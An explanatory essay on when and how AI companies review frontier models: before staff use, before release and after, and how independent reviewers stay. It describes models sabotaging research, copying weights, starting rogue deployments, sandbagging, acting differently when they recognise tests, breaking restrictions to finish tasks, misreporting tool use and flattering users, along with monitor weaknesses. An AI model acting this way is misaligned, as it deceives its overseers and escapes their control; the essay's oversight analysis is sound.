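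The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, although neither stopped all of OpenAI's work. Westover estimates that the United States leads China by several months, and thinks this lead is more secure than it looks because much Chinese progress builds on American progress. On that estimate, pauses of this length would use up only part of the lead. But OpenAI also competes with Anthropic and Google, and could lose customers to them in three weeks even if the United States stays ahead of China.

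OpenAI replies that safety lets progress go further, and that confidence in safety should increasingly determine how fast development proceeds. This is easier to accept if every leading developer has to stop at the same point, since none would fall behind by being careful. OpenAI has proposed shared rules of that kind. The first check would focus on how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI has not yet specified the threshold or what a company would have to do to pass.

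## What changes when review comes before staff use a model?

A company's staff usually start using a new model weeks or months before the public does. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it, according to Delaney and colleagues. They think this period has since become shorter, though companies rarely disclose its exact length, and some models may never be released. A review before staff use can examine a nearly finished model while the company can still keep it away from real work.

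### Why staff use is a stage of its own

A public chatbot mostly works with what its customers give it, but the version staff use can reach the company's messages and code and may run experiments on the machines that will train its successor. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI describes the move from isolated research to staff use as a major change in risk, because the model's actions then directly affect the systems the company uses to build and run its products.

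Staff may also have versions with fewer restrictions, such as the "helpful-only" models Delaney and colleagues describe, which lack the public version's safety filters. Researchers use them to find out what a model can do when it doesn't refuse, but a malicious employee could use them too. OpenAI's staff version, however, has the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons as the public one.

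In January 2025, METR argued that companies should test models for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and were wrong to concentrate their tests just before release. Testing just before release suits cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them, but a powerful model can harm the public before anyone outside the company has used it. A thief might copy it, an employee might use it to plan an attack, or the model might pursue its own aims by sabotaging research or copying its weights elsewhere. METR still considered tests before release necessary, because they can prevent many harms by outside users.

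METR's argument supports reviewing the risks of employee misuse and harm by the model at this stage, since the company can prevent both by withholding access. The argument is weaker for theft, which METR notes is possible as soon as the weights exist, so reviewers need to check security earlier. Delaney and colleagues add that a model in internal use is probably no easier to steal than one the company has already released.

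A company might reply that staff use is closely supervised and is a good way to find faults. OpenAI has published figures that support this. The trade publication IT Brief UK reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them during deliberate tests by staff, and no real conversation reached the highest severity level. The monitoring system also flagged every case that employees had reported separately.

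Those figures are encouraging, but employees report only what they notice, and they and the monitoring system could miss the same subtle sabotage. The figures also describe the models OpenAI was using that winter, and a model that works longer without supervision may behave differently.

### What reviewers can check

Before staff get access, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around safety and security restrictions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three kinds of evidence: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits. Reviewers have no data from staff use when they decide whether to allow it, so they depend more on the other evidence.

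Testers may also have little time. Anthropic held a 24-hour review before its staff used Claude Mythos Preview, according to Delaney and colleagues. The review included checks for whether the model was deliberately doing badly in tests of dangerous abilities. Testers can run many short tests in a day, but they can't watch a model complete a task that takes a week.

Reviewers can check the company's own arrangements without running the model. If engineers want it to repair code, reviewers can check whether it will only suggest changes or also be able to put them into the live product, and whether it can give itself further permissions. They can also check who can use the version without safety filters, whether the logs record every action, and whether anyone reads them. Permissions are easy to narrow at this stage because staff have not yet organised their work around them.

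When another AI model does the monitoring, reviewers need to know what share of known bad behaviour it catches and how often it raises false alarms. OpenAI requires employees who use its coding assistant to use, by default, an automatic check that refers potentially dangerous operations back to them. It also watches closely for attempts to send confidential data outside the company.

Delaney and colleagues warn that a misaligned model used to build its successor could corrupt the training data it writes or the grades it gives, and that the damage could build up over several generations and be hard to detect. If the model also helps write the successor's safety tests, the successor's reviewers may rely on faulty evidence. Reviewers should therefore decide, before staff use begins, which of these jobs the model may do and which results a person or an unrelated model must check.

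### A risk report for internal use

In April 2026, Delaney and colleagues proposed a standard report on the risks of internal use, which companies could also use to meet their legal duties in California, New York and the EU. It sorts the evidence by the source of the threat, which may be the model or an insider, and by three risk factors borrowed from criminal investigation: means, motive and opportunity. Some of the indicators are:

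| Source of threat | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Skill at programming and AI research, ability to hide its reasoning | Behaviour when it appears to be unobserved, cases of cheating on tasks | Permissions, amount of its code that enters products without human review |
| An employee or contractor | Extra help with weapons or cyberattacks, compared with public models | Background checks, breaches of security rules | Number of people with access to the weights or to unfiltered versions, logging |

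A company could argue that its model is safe because it can't carry out serious sabotage, but that argument will weaken as models become more capable. The company could instead rely on its controls. Controls can fail, so Delaney and colleagues want companies to attack their own controls regularly. For example, engineers can deliberately train a model to misbehave and check whether the monitoring catches it. Delaney and colleagues expect evidence about the model's motives to matter most in the long run, but this evidence is hard to get because some models behave well when a situation looks like a test. They recommend that companies provide evidence on capability, controls and motive.

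The company only has to show that internal use adds little to the risk from publicly available systems. This is fairly easy to test when the concern is an employee asking about viruses, because testers can put the same questions to a public model. It is much harder to test when the model can edit the company's training code, because no public model has that access.

Under the proposal, a company must provide a new report within 14 days when it uses a system riskier than any it has released and its previous safety argument no longer holds. The system might be riskier because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or reasons in a form that people can't read. A serious incident can also require a new report. The company must also report every three months, even if nothing important seems to have changed. One extra tool would not require a new report, but a dozen added over three months might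 make the system considerably more dangerous.

If the 14 days run from the start of staff use, employees could work with a model for two weeks before a regulator sees the argument for its safety. The company could avoid this by giving staff access only after the report is finished and approved. Delaney and colleagues also want each report to give the strongest counterarguments to its own conclusion and explain any missing evidence. They accept that reports can't replace technical safeguards and are of limited use if regulators can't judge them.

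### Limited use as a test

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that it had paused staff access to its long-running model because of behaviour that earlier tests had missed. It could catch the problem because access was still limited and monitored. This kind of restricted use also tests a model on real tasks at their full length.

For this to work, someone has to read the records and have the authority to withdraw access. The company also has to keep the model away from anything a single mistake could permanently damage. Otherwise it has just released the model early to its own employees. The approach resembles a phase I drug trial, except that trial volunteers have agreed to take the risk.

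Besides writing new tests, OpenAI trained the model to remember instructions better, having found that its models became worse at this during long tasks. It also added a monitoring system that follows a whole task, because a series of actions can be harmful even if each looks acceptable. The system can pause the work. OpenAI then repeated a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks before it published its account.

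This was reasonable evidence for giving a small group access again, but weaker evidence for going further. The repeated tasks covered only situations in which OpenAI had already noticed a problem, and the model did not necessarily behave the same way each time. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Mowshowitz praises the company for pausing and publishing the details, but objects that better memory and closer monitoring reduce the number of incidents without fixing the underlying misalignment, the model's willingness to break restrictions to finish a task. If he is right, a more capable model could misbehave in new ways, and reviewers should not assume that safeguards tested on its predecessor will be enough.

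### Opening a model to staff in steps

Suppose a company with 2,000 employees has a new model for long software projects. Reviewers test it, confirm that the logs work and practise cutting off access to it. The company then gives it to 50 employees for four weeks. The model works on copies of the company's code, so it can propose changes but can't affect the live product.

If each employee gives the model five tasks per working day, the group completes 5,000 tasks. Suppose the monitoring finds no serious failures. Statisticians have a rule of thumb for this situation, which gives an upper limit with about 95% confidence:

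highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of tasks without a failure

The limit here is 6 failures in 10,000 tasks. Together, all 2,000 employees would give the model 10,000 tasks a day, so even after a trial with no detected failures, there could still be up to six serious failures a day. If the monitoring catches only half of all failures, that figure rises to 12. Both figures assume that other employees' tasks resemble those in the trial. The company therefore has good reason to add more people, but not to open the model to everyone at once.

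Before more staff get access, reviewers should have read every alert and seen the model finish some tasks as long as the longest that staff will give it. They should also compare the alerts with the problems employees reported. If a serious failure occurs, the company should close access until it understands the cause. It should do the same if an employee notices a minor failure that the monitoring missed and that suggests it would miss serious ones too.

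The company might next admit 300 employees with the same permissions. They will use the model for more varied tasks, and someone is more likely to misuse it, so the company needs to have checked its vetting and filters. It will also get about six times as many alerts. If reviewers fall behind, the company should stop adding people until they catch up.

Reviewers should time both the detection of a problem and the whole response to the alert. When a research model at OpenAI gained limited internet access during training in September 2026, monitoring detected it within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, 日本時事新聞 reports. But stopping the work took about two and a half hours. A company that finds a similar delay in a practice run should fix it before giving the model to more people.

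Then the company can consider more permissions, such as letting the model change shared code or start its own experiments. Months of good behaviour without a permission are weak evidence of how the model will use it. Reviewers should first test the permission on a copy of the system, including with a model that engineers have trained to misbehave. They should then turn it on for the original 50 employees. Adding one permission at a time makes it easier to find the cause if something goes wrong.

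Further training complicates this, because the 5,000 clean tasks come from the old version of the model. A much stronger version should go back to the small group. But a company that updates its internal model every week and starts again each time will never get past that group. Reviewers therefore have to decide in advance which changes are small enough for the approval to carry over, and track how these changes add up.

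Some of the model's work, such as thousands of judgements about whether a successor's answers are safe, is very hard to check after a failure, even with a full record of what the model has done. The model should get that kind of work last, if at all.

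## What can a review just before release still change?

Just before release, reviewers can still decide who gets the model, what it will do for those users, and whether to release it at all. They can base those decisions on the product customers will use, but they can no longer choose what the model learned. By then, the company has paid for the training, and its staff have usually worked with the model for weeks.

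### What is left to adjust

Suppose a company finds that its finished chatbot is unusually good at virology. It can still train the model a little further to refuse dangerous requests, and add filters to check questions before they reach the model and answers before they reach the customer. It can rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. It can also restrict the model to laboratories whose identity it has checked, limit how much each account can ask, charge more, or postpone or cancel the launch.

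Some of these measures are much weaker than others. A high price deters spammers, who need millions of cheap answers, but does little to deter someone who needs a single good one. Usage limits also do little to stop that person, although they give the company more time to notice a customer who keeps asking about the same virus.

Filters are stronger, but they miss some dangerous conversations and stop some harmless ones. Suppose customers have 100 million conversations with the chatbot, and in 1,000 of them someone wants help with a weapon. A filter that catches 95% of those, and wrongly stops one harmless conversation in 1,000, will miss 50 dangerous conversations and interrupt about 100,000 harmless ones. Many of the people it interrupts will be biologists. The company can loosen the filter for customers it has vetted. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on a model for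 life-science research, lists "trust-based access" among the model's safeguards.

Reviews just before release can still lead companies to add safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did this for new models in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies still released the models.

None of these measures removes what the model learned in training. If reviewers find at this point that the training data included pirated books, or that a badly designed reward trained the model to hide its shortcuts, the company has to accept the fault, mask it with safeguards or repeat some of the training.

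Publishing the weights permanently removes most of the remaining options, because the company can enforce filters, account checks and usage limits only on its own machines.

| Adjustment | Model on the company's servers | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The company can repeat it and replace the model | Anyone with a copy can train it away |
| Filters and system prompt | The company can change them within hours | Whoever runs the copy can leave them out |
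| Access, usage limits and price | The company can change them for each account | The company has no control over copies |
| Delay or cancellation | Possible before launch, and the company can withdraw the model later | Possible only before publication |

For a model with published weights, then, the release review is the last one that can prevent anything.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Engineers call this fault sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of how the update got through review.

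The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, the model's memory and fresher data. One rewarded the model during reinforcement learning based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The combined model did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and OpenAI compared their reactions with reactions to the old one. The launch process included no test for sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

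Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model. Some were concerned about its tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between good metrics and a few people's unease, and it relied on the metrics.

The rollout of the GPT‑4o update began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

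Afterwards, OpenAI changed its rules so that behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch. They can do so even if the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B test results look good. Until then, OpenAI had used its tests for deception and made-up facts mostly to track progress.

A reviewer could have suspected the fault before training began. People like to hear that they are right, so a model rewarded for pleasing them may well learn to agree with them. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o. But user ratings are often a useful signal, and the trouble seems to have come partly from the combination of changes. No one could have been fairly sure until after post-training, when testers had the combined model and became uneasy about it.

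So the review came at a workable time, but it lacked a suitable test and a rule that gave the testers' opinion some weight. An earlier review would have helped mainly by giving someone a reason to write the test. The A/B test was a poor substitute because it measured whether users liked the answers, and the new reward had encouraged much the same thing.

The repair was easy because OpenAI still had the old version and needed only about a day to restore it. But the rollback could not undo any harm the model had done over that weekend to people who took its advice on a quarrel or an illness.

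### Grok's edited photographs

xAI had a worse failure at release a few months later. Around the turn of 2026, users of the social network X found that they could ask Grok, xAI's chatbot, to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, so that they appeared nearly undressed. Grok posted the results publicly. In January xAI restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers. The British government objected that this merely turned the making of unlawful images into a premium service. Within days xAI said that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes.

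Both of these measures were available before launch. A reviewer could also have seen the danger without knowing anything about Grok's training, because it came from how the product worked. Anyone could submit a stranger's photograph, and the answer appeared in public. Someone who had examined only the model's knowledge, months earlier, might have missed this. A release review is well placed to catch such a fault if the company holds one and acts on its findings.

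### How long the reviewers get

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving testers days, sometimes less than a week, to examine its most powerful models. Testers had six months with GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which recounts the report. Johannes Heidecke of OpenAI replied that automated testing had let the company strike "a good balance," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

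The comparison with GPT-4 is a little unfair, because that model was a large step beyond its predecessor. Many later releases have been updates, and nobody could spend six months on each. Automation saves time on tests that already exist, but it helps less with a problem like sycophancy in GPT-4o, for which OpenAI had not yet written a test.

Twenty working days is a common benchmark for outside testers. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least that long as appropriate for most systemic risks, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. METR received GPT-5 on July 10, 2025, twenty working days before its release on August 7, and shared preliminary results on August 1. That left OpenAI six days to act on them, which is long enough to tighten a filter but not to repeat much training. The time between results and launch therefore matters at least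 as much as the time spent testing.

The public dates for 2026 releases mostly show when testing ended. Forkast reports that the US government cleared GPT-5.6 for release on June 26 and that the model went live on July 9. METR (2026) published its evaluation of one version, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the day of the clearance. For the evaluation, METR had access to the final model, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw reasoning.

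Testers do not always get to examine the final product. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, could not properly check the final safeguards on GPT-5.5 after OpenAI had fixed a problem with them. OpenAI said that its own campaigns with outside testers had confirmed the fix. It may well have been right, but a last-minute repair creates a new version that earlier tests do not cover. A company that leaves no time to retest loses the main advantage of late review, which is the chance to examine the version that will be released.

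Safety documents can also come out after a model's release. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published its model card, a summary of the model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. When a card is late, customers have to decide whether to use the model without that information, though the testing itself may have been done on time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated the day of the launch and includes evaluations by the UK institute and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour.

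Some outside testers are now starting earlier. In November 2026, Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months and follow models through training, testing and internal use. Transluce, another research group, said in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it had agreed to six weeks on site.

### Replaying old conversations

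Release reviewers can test the finished model in the situations its customers will create, which nobody can do at the planning stage. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes in detail OpenAI's method for doing this, called deployment simulation.

The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations between users and the current model, after removing information that could identify anyone. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and count the known kinds, such as forbidden sexual content or lying about the use of a tool. The count gives a forecast:

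forecast rate = misbehaving replies ÷ all replies

After release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations and compare the results. They studied about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

OpenAI's most quoted result, 92%, comes from 13 cases in which some kind of forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common when a new model replaced an old one. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them. OpenAI's older tests, built from prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, got 7 right, or 54%, about as good as tossing a coin. The 92% doesn't measure how well the simulation predicts the size of a change, and with only 13 cases, its true accuracy on direction could plausibly be as low as two-thirds. Across all the kinds of misbehaviour that the researchers tracked, its accuracy was 84%.

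The forecasts of misbehavior rates in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) were typically off by a factor of 1.5. If a model really misbehaved in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. Some forecasts were much further off. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, and did so 21 times as often as predicted. Williams and colleagues blame most of their largest errors on differences between the simulation and the live product, which engineers can reduce.

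They also tested the method harder by fixing their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation was no more accurate on average than assuming the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. Reviewers most need to hear about the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation beat that assumption for 8 of them.

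A replay cannot show what people will do with abilities that the old model lacked. It is also likely to miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Yet if 500 million people each had one conversation a week, that failure would happen about 50 times a week. Reviewers therefore still need testers who look for the worst case.

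Agents are harder to simulate, because a model that acts on live systems during the replay could do the damage reviewers are trying to predict. The researchers instead had another model imitate the tools, giving it access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time and a store of past tool responses. When a third model had to pick the real session out of a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

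OpenAI replayed 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions and found that GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. A company can run such a replay before staff get the model, so it can gain part of the advantage of late review somewhat earlier. Outsiders can do something similar with public collections of conversations, although forecasts based on those were less accurate.

### Models that recognise a test

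Release decisions depend heavily on tests, which models can increasingly distinguish from real use. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities could go undetected as a result. Reviewing training data or rewards avoids this problem, because neither changes when someone inspects it.

Williams and colleagues measured how easily a model can recognise conventional tests. They showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the records from each group of conventional tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Exam-style questions made many of the tests recognisable.

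A model that recognises a test may not behave better in it. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. For instance, a model that thinks it is being graded on finishing a job might ignore a warning that it would respect in ordinary use.

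Because models do not always behave better under examination, reviewers cannot correct test results simply by treating every good score as somewhat too good. A bad score may also be misleading, and a company could delay a safe model because of it.

Reviewers also cannot rely on a model to write down that it suspects a test. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for an earlier version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have suspected a test less often, or it may have suspected one as often and written about it less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new test, based on the Hugging Face incident, of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the released product, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. Astra may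 also have suspected a test without writing so, and the result is a large improvement only if it would behave the same way in real work.

### Review after release

Some harms, such as manipulation, become visible only when many people use a model. The ways people use a model also change. OpenAI admits that people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a main focus of its safety work. Flattery that is merely a nuisance in an answer about a poem is dangerous in one about whether to stop taking medication, and OpenAI could learn how common such questions had become only from how people used ChatGPT.

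A gradual release lets reviewers learn this while fewer people are exposed. Suppose a fault seriously harms one user in a million each week. If a company with 500 million users gives the new model to 1% of them, the fault will harm about five people in the first week, compared with 500 if everyone gets it. OpenAI released Astra this way, first to a limited set of organisations and then, over the following days, to paying customers. A few days is enough to catch a common fault, but probably not one that harms about five people a week.

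Starting with a small release also doesn't help if the company tracks the wrong metrics. The A/B test of GPT-4o was a small release, and its results were reassuring. Before each step of the release, reviewers need to decide what to look for and have a working copy of the old version they can switch back to without waiting for a meeting.

Deployment simulation can make this monitoring more useful, because the company has already recorded how often it expects each kind of misbehaviour. If it forecast 2 cases in 100,000 replies and finds 35, it knows within days that its review missed something, and it can look for the reason before the next model. In December 2026, OpenAI still listed the method among its ways of measuring alignment.

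Withdrawing a model gets harder as people come to depend on it. OpenAI replaced an overly flattering version of GPT-4o after four days with little difficulty. But when it tried to retire GPT-4o at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that it brought the model back for paying customers within days.

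## Can reviewers who join early stay independent?

A reviewer who joins a project early may later have to judge her own work. Suppose a safety specialist advises a team in March on its data filters and training rewards, then has to decide in September whether the finished model is safe to release. Saying no would partly mean admitting that her advice failed. She has also spent six months hearing the team's reasons for its choices. She relies on the team's members to invite her to meetings and show her disappointing results, and they can consult her less if she objects too often.

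A reviewer who arrives two weeks before launch has none of these ties, but doesn't know which tests the team dropped or what went wrong during training, and may not even know which records to ask for. Customers may already be expecting the model, so an objection does the company more harm than it would have earlier in development. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes periodic assessment of a whole company as more promising than review at release.

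### Adviser, approver and auditor

How much independence a reviewer needs depends on the job. An adviser helps the team make better decisions. An approver decides whether the model may pass a gate. An auditor checks whether the company did what it promised and whether its advisers and approvers did their jobs.

A reviewer can advise on one model and approve another. She can probably advise on and approve the same model when the decision is small and reversible, such as letting ten more employees use it. For a release or a large training run, someone other than the adviser should decide. That approver can still join early by telling the team months in advance what evidence she will want. She might ask for evidence that a filter catches 95% of dangerous requests, and leave the team and its advisers to build the filter.

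An auditor should have done neither job on the model they audit. Similarly, American law generally bars accountants from auditing a listed company if they designed its financial information systems.

Advisers need protection too, because they join early. Under the GDPR, a company may not dismiss or penalise its data protection officer for doing the job. The officer reports to the highest level of management and may not hold another post that creates a conflict of interest. Frontier AI companies could adopt the same rules for safety advisers without waiting for a law.

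### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Aircraft certification is a well-documented case of early reviewers who lacked independence. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work on its behalf. Boeing's representatives could follow a design from the start and knew the aircraft far better than a visiting official could, but Boeing paid and managed them.

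The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a reading from a single sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The US House transportation committee's 2020 final report describes a 2012 simulator session in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Several of Boeing's representatives knew about the session, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

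The FAA's knowledge of MCAS also went out of date. In 2016 Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, and an international panel of regulators later found that the company had not fully updated its certification documents to reflect the change. An early review of MCAS was of little use after that unless somebody reopened it.

Working for the government was not enough to make reviewers effective either. The House committee criticised FAA managers for overruling their own technical experts in Boeing's favour. In 2020, Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individuals who do the work and prohibited companies from interfering with them.

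Boeing's representatives at least acted for a regulator that could refuse to certify the aircraft. A safety reviewer at an AI company usually has no such regulator to turn to, so pressure from managers could affect the review more.

### When companies consult their responsible-AI staff

Interviews with people who work on the ethics and social effects of AI suggest that many of them have little say over when they join. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners and found that companies often acted only in response to outside pressure, such as bad publicity, and judged the practitioners' work by unsuitable measures. A quarterly report, for instance, wouldn't show that a reviewer had prevented a scandal.

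Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 such workers for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. Many had to persuade product teams to listen to them, and they depended on personal relationships that disappeared whenever the company reorganised. They also bore much of the personal risk of raising objections. These are small studies of people's own accounts, mostly from before the current generation of models, so they can't show how often a review changed a product. They suggest that reviewers may depend on a team's goodwill no matter when they join. A rule requiring teams to consult them would reduce that dependence.

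A reviewer who cannot block a decision can still resign, which can alert the public but also removes someone who knew where the problems were. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October 2026, calling its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. It had paused training twice in the preceding weeks, which supports its reply, but a company can pause after an incident and still discourage objections beforehand.

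### Meta's automated reviews

In 2019 Meta, then called Facebook, agreed to pay $5 billion to settle Federal Trade Commission charges that it had deceived users about their control over their data. The settlement also required the company to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before release. Its reviewers considered other harms too, such as those to children.

In May 2025 the American broadcaster NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision with a list of requirements. Before launch, the team itself would confirm that it had met them. People would review a project if it raised new risks or the team asked them to.

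Meta said in its defence that it would automate only low-risk decisions and keep human experts for novel or complex ones. But according to NPR, the documents showed that the company was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation, telling staff that automated checks had replaced many of its manual reviews.

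Meta's approach has some advantages. A team can use a questionnaire on the first day of a project, and managers can't change its result by complaining about delay. Most product changes are probably routine. But the system relies on the team's own description of its product, so a risk that the team hasn't noticed may never reach a human expert. The team also takes over part of the approver's job when it confirms that it has met the requirements.

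Independent reviewers could limit the damage by rechecking a random sample. Suppose the system approves 9,000 projects a year, 45 of which should have had a human review. If the reviewers recheck one project in 20, they will find about two of the 45. Finding two would not protect the public from the rest, but it would show the company that its questionnaire misses projects that need human review.

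### METR's access to four companies

METR has tried to learn what insiders know while staying independent. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The companies also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company was about to release anything.

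It could therefore examine whether the AI agents already working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. A release review would probably miss this question. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it very hard to shut down.

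The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could redact their own private information. They could also withdraw silently before approving the use of that information, so a company that disliked where the assessment was heading could have left without readers learning that it had taken part. METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected the design of the exercise and some of its judgements. It avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't very relevant to its conclusions.

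According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for assessing these risks, but companies give it access and free use of their models. Refusing payment removes one reason to please a company, but METR still can't do the work if the company withdraws access.

### Agreement and criticism

METR's reviews of Anthropic's regular Risk Reports are better evidence of whether METR can criticise a company it depends on. METR (2026) judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of automated AI research. METR then updated its review to anticipate changes to the report, and published both versions with an account of the differences. Publishing both is a useful precaution when a reviewer's comments help shape the document under review, because readers can still see the original verdict.

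In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the estimate in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

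Anthropic could have vetoed this review or redacted any of it, but it did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after hearing from the company and kept all their conclusions. But they worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could not check the report's claims against the company's systems.

METR had much more access for two documents it published in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other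 developers move faster.

That is a plausible reason, but the redactions mean readers have to take more on trust. Deeper access gives evaluators more evidence, and more of it is the kind a company will want to keep secret. METR could at least disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on the hidden material.

These reviews show that METR will disagree with Anthropic in public, but they don't test what would happen if METR found that the risk was high and that Anthropic should delay a profitable model.

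### Embedded assessments

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., September 2026) proposes that outside evaluators work in a developer's offices with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. Two early trials preceded the paper. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They couldn't question the model involved or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly, and they had to hand much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents.

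Charnock and colleagues want future assessments to run continuously, so that evaluators are present before an incident and can check whether repairs still work months later. The company and the evaluators would agree on access and legal protection in advance. The company would have to give the evaluators its reasons for refusing any request for information. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, from which the company could remove sensitive facts but not unfavourable findings.

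A senior employee would have to respond to the evaluators' findings, and the evaluators would take serious or unresolved concerns to the board or a similar body. Eventually, they could also go to the government if the company failed to act. The proposal does not give them the power to stop a training run.

The arrangement doesn't entirely stop evaluators from judging their own work. Evaluators who find a weakness, recommend a repair and later test that repair are acting as advisers as well as auditors. A company could ask a different organisation to test important repairs, although few have the necessary skills.

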